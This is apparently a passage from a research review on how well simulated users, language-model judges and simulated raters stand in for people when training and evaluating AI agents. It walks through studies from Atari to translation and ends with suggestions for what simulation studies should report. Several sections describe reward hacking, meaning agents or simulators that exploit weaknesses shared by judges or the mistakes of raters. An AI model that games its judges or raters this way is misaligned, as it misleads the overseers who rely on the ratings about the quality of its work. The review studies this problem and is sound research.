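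Jeong and colleagues tested persistence with 735 real conversations that ended after eight exchanges. After each exchange, a model predicted whether the user would leave. GPT 5.4 predicted a departure in only 26 per cent of the conversations, Qwen in 48 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 59 per cent. The models picked the right moment in 4 to 11 per cent. With strong steering, Qwen predicted a departure in 67 per cent of the conversations, but it picked the right moment no more often, and many of the predicted departures came right after the first exchange. A simulated user that gives up more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

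Helpful simulated users make an agent look more capable than it is. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark 63.6 per cent of the time with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time when one of three leading language models played the user. About a quarter of the simulated successes would therefore disappear with real users. Two small models without special training instead lowered the success rate by 15 and 16 points. With simulators trained for the role, the rate was within about 10 points of the human result.

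The error also affects what the agent learns. If a customer always volunteers the order number, the agent has no reason to learn to ask for it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far such differences can distort the results. Let δᵢ measure how much the probabilities of the simulated user's replies differ from a real user's at turn i, counting from 0. Over H turns, the agent's return with real users differs from its return with simulated ones by at most

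R × (Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1))

where R is the largest possible reward for one turn. An early difference has a larger weight because it can change every later turn. With R = 1 and a difference of 0.1 at every turn, the limit is 1.5 after five turns and 5.5 after ten. It grows faster than the conversation, from 30 to 55 per cent of the highest possible return. The limit describes the worst case, and an actual conversation may recover from an unrealistic reply.

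### When several judges make the same mistake

Researchers often combine several language-model judges so that their errors cancel out. Suh and colleagues averaged two during training and used a majority vote of three others for one of their tests. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, the average of m judges has an error variance of

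σ² × (c + (1 − c)/m)

Averaging the ratings of four judges reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5 per cent, and adding more judges can never bring it below half.

Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20 per cent of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10.4 per cent of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 13.1 per cent of the time. Adding more such judges would bring the first figure towards zero but the second only towards 10 per cent.

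The remaining mistakes are also the easiest for an agent to exploit, because an answer that every judge overrates gets a high rating every time. Language models can be expected to share mistakes, since many of them learn from similar text and similar human judgements. The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues also made many of the same errors as one another. Testing an agent with different judges from those used in training, as Suh and colleagues did, can reveal that it has exploited a weakness of one model, but not a weakness that all the models share.

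### Making simulated users more human

Training simulated users on messages that people wrote can make them more realistic. Suh and colleagues compared a simulator trained on WildChat with three versions of a role-playing model, keeping the judges, the scoring rules and the initial assistant the same. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the initial one on WildBench, and its average score out of 100 in conversations with two kinds of simulated user.

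| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Score with the same simulated user | Score with the WildChat-trained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9% | 86.8 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing with a random personality | 61.3% | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The assistant that scored highest in its own training environment won least often on WildBench. Its training score was high partly because its simulated user was undemanding. Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve the assistant, but enlarging the WildChat-trained simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. Without training on people's messages, a larger model may write more fluently but behave no more like a person.

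Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants with 283 people, who worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, participants chose the better of two assistants' replies, shown side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the initial one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the basic role-playing user 57.3 per cent of the time. The role-playing user had produced no measurable improvement, with a win rate of 50.6 per cent against the initial assistant. The judges were the same, so these differences came from the messages the assistants had practised on. The human test covered only writing, and on WildBench the simulator made no clear difference to mathematics or programming.

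*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* addresses simulated users that accept wrong answers or reveal the right ones. The researchers trained two small assistants of the same kind, one with a prompted user and one with a calibrated user, which had been trained on examples of how users respond. Accuracy in maths conversations rose from 82.3 per cent before training to 89.3 per cent with the prompted user and 91.5 per cent with the calibrated one. The difference between the two trained assistants is small compared with the variation between three repeated experiments. In document editing, training with the prompted user lowered the assistant's BLEU score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with the calibrated user raised it to 34.6.

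The example conversations in these experiments came from a larger language model that played the user and knew the correct answers, although Wang and colleagues describe the calibration as matching human behaviour. The results show that a better simulated user can help, but they do not show that this one resembles people. The researchers also did not test the assistants with people.

Training a simulator to reproduce a user's exact reply has a drawback, since the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a reply for being hard to tell from the real one. A language-model judge sees the user's earlier messages and both replies, then gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

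(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell the two apart, earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or more earns 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing by seeming far more human than the person. The researchers added this cap because simulators had exploited the judge in early experiments.

In a test with 360 people, participants mistook the simulated chat message for the real one 57 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so the simulator may have learned to exaggerate what people regard as human. A second simulator, trained to match the content of the real reply, scored 50 per cent. On discussions from the online forum Reddit, the two simulators scored 50 and 52 per cent respectively. Participants judged only single messages, and a simulator that writes convincingly may still be too patient or give inaccurate ratings. Wang and colleagues did not use the simulator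 to train an assistant.

*MIMESIS* combines several of these approaches. Its simulator was trained first on human conversations, then on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies, and finally on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. On a benchmark that compares simulated users with real ones, the simulator scored 94.0 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Most of the advantage came from how it revealed information and paced the conversation.

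The researchers then trained agents in several environments and tested them in eight environments, with nine simulated users that none of the agents had encountered. Agents trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine users.

Adding a coach raised the average to 31.1. The coach is a language model that reads the simulated user's private thought and next message after each of the agent's replies, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. The agent's network calculates the probability of every word in its original reply twice, with and without the note. Training reinforces each word with a weight of

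1 / (1 + (p / p′)^β)

where p is the word's probability without the note, p′ its probability with the note, and β a positive constant. At β = 1, a word that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.67, and one that it makes half as probable gets 0.33. The agent thus receives feedback on individual words, which no rating of a turn or a conversation provides. The coaching part of the training never makes a word less probable directly, so the agent still depends on the task reward to discourage bad replies.

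All nine users in the final test were language models, including five general-purpose models like those that had made the τ-bench agent look too successful. The consistent gains show that the agents did not merely adapt to their training simulator, but the researchers did not test whether the agents also serve people better.

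## How well results with simulated ratings hold for people

A result obtained with a simulated rater holds for people only if their errors harm learning about as much as the simulated errors do, and if they want what the reward measures. Researchers often don't test whether it holds. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than the authors.

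### Games and robots in 2017

In the best-known comparison, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave the same tasks to contractors and to a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the contractors answered 700 comparisons per task. Depending on the task, a human answer ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. On seven Atari games, the contractors answered 5,500 comparisons per game. In most games, agents trained on these answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on as many simulated answers. They often matched agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers.

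Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may have three causes: contractors made mistakes, those working on the same run disagreed with one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers covered the same stretches of play. Of these, a simulated rater with a fixed error rate reproduces only the mistakes. In the game Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because clips of one or two seconds are hard to follow.

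On two tasks, agents trained on people's ratings did better than agents trained on simulated ones. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and this helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it rarely earns a reward. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one, which a simulated rater that derives its answers from the game's score cannot do.

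Each result with human raters comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. On two robot tasks, the human rater was one of the researchers. The comparison therefore shows that people's answers can train such agents, but gives only a rough idea of how much worse those answers are than perfect ones.

### Mistakes and different goals

A person's answer can contradict the true reward because she made a mistake or wants something else. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to separate these causes. They trained agents on nine Atari games with recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 preferences. Human and simulated preferences led to similar scores in most games. Human preferences led to higher scores in Beamrider and clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

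The contractors' mistake rate was between 5 and 10 per cent. When a simulated rater erred at these rates, the agents' scores hardly changed in most games but dropped considerably in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore explain part of the result with human raters in that game, but probably little of it in Breakout and Pong.

In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

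Simulated ratings with a realistic error rate would have predicted the human results in most of the games. They would not have revealed the problem in Breakout and Pong, where the contractors were teaching the agents a slightly different task.

### Two studies with human ratings

White and colleagues tested ratings with 20 people who had no experience with the tasks. Seven taught a simulated robot called Cheetah to run, seven taught another to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings of good or bad and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order. The agents then continued training without the participants.

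Agents trained on ratings earned at least as much true reward as those trained on preferences. This may be partly because participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences. However, each preference covers two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17. They found ratings less demanding and felt more successful with them, but liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

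One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah agent with a final reward below −10, while most other participants' agents ended above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task, which simulated raters do only if programmed to. They also report separate results for the best three participants on each task. Ratings had a clearer advantage in this group, but choosing participants by their results removes the variation that a human study is meant to measure.

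This study compares two kinds of human feedback. It provides little evidence about how simulated ratings compare with human ones, because the researchers had used simulated ratings on different robots, Walker and Quadruped.

The study of R4 compares it with RbRL using ratings from eight people. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and could replay clips or skip any they were unsure about. For each participant and task, the researchers used 100 ratings to train five reward models, and trained a new agent on each. Although the participants used the rating scale in very different ways, R4 had higher average returns than RbRL on both tasks, with −28 against −45 for the arm and 1,410 against 724 for the hopping robot.

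On the arm task, agents trained on human ratings performed similarly to agents trained on simulated ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* concludes that R4 copes well with human variation. But the clips that participants rated had an average return of about −13, and the agents trained on them did worse than that by the true reward. With simulated ratings of a different set of recordings, R4 had reached only −20. Human and simulated ratings may have given similar results partly because agents didn't learn this task well from either.

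One possible cause is that all the ratings came from a fixed set of recordings, so nobody rated what the new agents did. Christiano and colleagues found that this can cause serious failures even when the simulated answers are perfect. In Pong, agents trained only on early answers sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

The instructions also made the participants more like a simulated rater by telling them which behaviour was better, for example that staying at the target was better than reaching it and leaving. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or AI. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no significant difference between teachers with and without a computing background on two simple tasks, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference. On one task, the agents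 averaged 642 with teachers who had a computing background and 328 with the others, with margins of error of 238 and 408.

### Students rating translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) measured how reliable human ratings of translations are and what a translation system learns from them. They asked students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs. Some translations appeared twice to test whether each student judged them the same way both times.

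The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, after adjusting for each one's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Of students with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent students | 0.51 (8 students) | 0.39 (5 students) |

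The two kinds of feedback were about equally reliable at first, and the difference in self-consistency could be due to chance. Ratings ended up more reliable because the researchers could correct for harsh and generous students by subtracting each student's average and dividing by the spread of that student's ratings.

The students found comparing slightly easier, with an average of 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for rating. White and colleagues found the opposite with robots, so which method takes less effort seems to depend on the material. Students who rated had to weigh different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

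An agreement of 0.28 is low, but averaging helps. If α is the agreement between single ratings, the agreement between averages of m ratings is roughly

mα / (1 + (m − 1)α)

For α = 0.28, this gives 0.44 with two ratings per translation and 0.86 with 16. As with language-model judges, averaging does not remove mistakes that the raters share.

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the feedback to adapt a translation system that had never trained on TED talks. The original system had a BLEU score of 27.0. The table shows the scores after training. They computed the simulated feedback from BLEU for the same translations.

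| Training method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| With a reward model learned from ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| With a reward model learned from preferences | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Human feedback worked almost exactly as well as simulated feedback, and ratings worked better than preferences in both cases. Using only the eight most consistent students raised agreement considerably but left the BLEU score at 28.1.

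This match calls for caution because the "human" reward model learned mostly from simulated ratings. Eight hundred translations are too few to train a reward model, so the researchers added 90,000 others with simulated BLEU scores, and about four in five training batches came from these. The main results do not include a model trained on the added scores alone, so they don't show how much the students' ratings contributed.

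The amount of feedback mattered much more than its source. When the system received a new simulated score for every translation it tried, it reached 32.5. A simulation with unlimited ratings, like the one by Nguyen and colleagues, can overestimate how well a system will learn from human raters, even if it models their errors perfectly.

### Star ratings from customers

By contrast, ratings from ordinary users did not improve translation. eBay customers could rate the translated title of a product from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, trained a system on 148,000 of these ratings, covering about 69,000 titles. Its BLEU score fell slightly, from 28.4 to 28.2. Training with the same ratings shuffled randomly among the translations gave the same score, so the system had learned nothing from them.

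The same methods had worked with simulated ratings of product titles, according to the student study. A reward model also learned simulated BLEU scores easily, and its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.88. For the customers' star ratings, the correlation was 0.12.

The researchers had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again. The annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, partly because many titles are strings of keywords that are hard to judge, so their ratings are a weak standard. But the customers' ratings may also have reflected things other than translation quality, because customers had no instructions on what the stars meant, saw a picture of the product beside the title, and may have been rating the product or the purchase. Half of the titles had five stars.

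If the customers' errors had been random and J clearly positive, the system should have learned something from 148,000 ratings. Collecting more ratings does not help if they measure something other than what was intended.

The study also shows how easily such ratings can appear to work. Training only on five-star titles raised the score by 6 points, to 34.4. But training on a random selection of the same number of translations reached 34.2, and training on all of them reached 34.5. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training on translated product titles, not from the star ratings.

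Customers' clicks were more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded words in the title that matched the search. The share of matching words was 68 per cent with this reward, up from 63 per cent when training on the same translations without it. A click is also a flawed rating, but it depends more directly on whether the customer recognised what they were looking for.

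The students and the eBay customers differed in their instructions, language skills, number of ratings per translation and type of text, all of which affect ratings. A simulation based on the students' careful ratings would therefore have predicted the customers' ratings poorly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) conclude that research on learning from people may have to include the design of the rating interface, because it influences the reward that the agent learns.

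### Is simulation a fair guide?

Learning tolerated a great deal of human variation, which supports the use of simulation. Contractors, students and participants with very different rating scales all trained agents, often with results close to those from simulated feedback. *ICPL* (2024), a method that uses language models to learn from preferences, argues more modestly that error-free simulated preferences are probably easier to learn from than human ones, so a method that fails with them is unlikely to work with people. Simulation can therefore help researchers discard bad methods before testing them with people, although people sometimes give better guidance than the true reward, as they did in Ant and Enduro.

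Critics can reply that the tasks are too simple. Nearly everyone can tell whether a one-legged robot is hopping or has fallen over, for example. Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University argues in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents succeed in games because the rewards are accurate, unambiguous and plentiful, while human feedback is often none of these. Some simulated raters designed to be imperfect still give similarly clear feedback. *PB²* (2025), for instance, simulates inconsistency only when two trajectories are similar, on the grounds that people find these hard to compare.

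People can depart from the true reward even when the difference is visible. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's return displayed above it to help with close comparisons. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

A more serious objection is that nearly all of these studies judged the agents by the same reward or BLEU score that generated the simulated ratings. An agent that learns to avoid clumsy movements because people dislike them gets no credit for it, and may lose points. Human ratings can therefore look worse than simulated ones when they capture preferences that the score leaves out. Equal scores also don't show that people would be equally happy with two agents.

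The backflips are an exception because no reward for them existed. White and colleagues watched the best backflip from each method and thought the one learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind. This is the right kind of comparison, but the researchers made it themselves and considered only the best results.

On balance, the evidence supports simulation for the narrow purpose of predicting how well an algorithm handles scattered mistakes by attentive raters who share the experimenter's goal. Simulation wrongly predicted success in Pong, where raters had a different goal, and on eBay, where they were perhaps judging something else.

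### A test that would separate the two views

A better test would use a task in which people care about something that the true reward leaves out. Suppose the robot's reward covers the door and the chair but not how close it comes to the watcher's feet. Researchers would train three agents on the same number of ratings:

- one on ratings from people
- one on simulated ratings whose errors match those the same people made
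- one on simulated ratings without errors

They would then compare the agents by the true reward, and also ask new people to choose between them without knowing which is which.

If simulation is a fair guide, the agents trained on human ratings and on matched simulated ratings should earn the same true return, and people should like them equally. If simulation only appears to work because of the measure chosen, the two may earn the same true return while people clearly prefer one. People might prefer the agent trained on human ratings because it keeps away from their feet, or the other agent because the first has learned to exploit its raters' mistakes. Repeating the test on harder tasks would show whether the agreement seen so far depends on the tasks being easy.

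The test would not need to be large. If people chose one agent 55 per cent of the time, about 400 independent comparisons would put the result two standard errors from an even split. Comparisons by the same person are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more.

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to this design when they gave a simulated rater approximately the same error rate as the contractors, but they did not ask people which agent played better.

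### What a simulation should report

Most simulations will never include such a test, but they can still be more informative about people. The studies above suggest what to report:

- The source of the error settings. If they come from measurements, readers need to know who the raters were, what instructions they had and what they saw on the screen.
- How consistent each rater is and how far raters agree, as separate figures. The translation study could separate them because its students judged some items twice.
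- How errors depend on the behaviour and on the moment. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (2024), which simulates scores for trajectories, warns that real raters get tired and that the trajectories they have just seen may influence their next score. The virtual dog experiment found such an influence.
- The human time that the ratings would take. At 14 ratings a minute, 1,000 ratings take over an hour and 10,000 take about 12 hours, without breaks.
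- The error level at which the method fails, next to the level measured in people.
- Results for each simulated rater as well as the average, since someone who trains a personal agent gets only one result.
- A control with shuffled ratings, which would reveal an improvement that has nothing to do with the ratings.
- A measure of success other than the reward that generated the ratings, ideally the judgement of people who took no part in the training.
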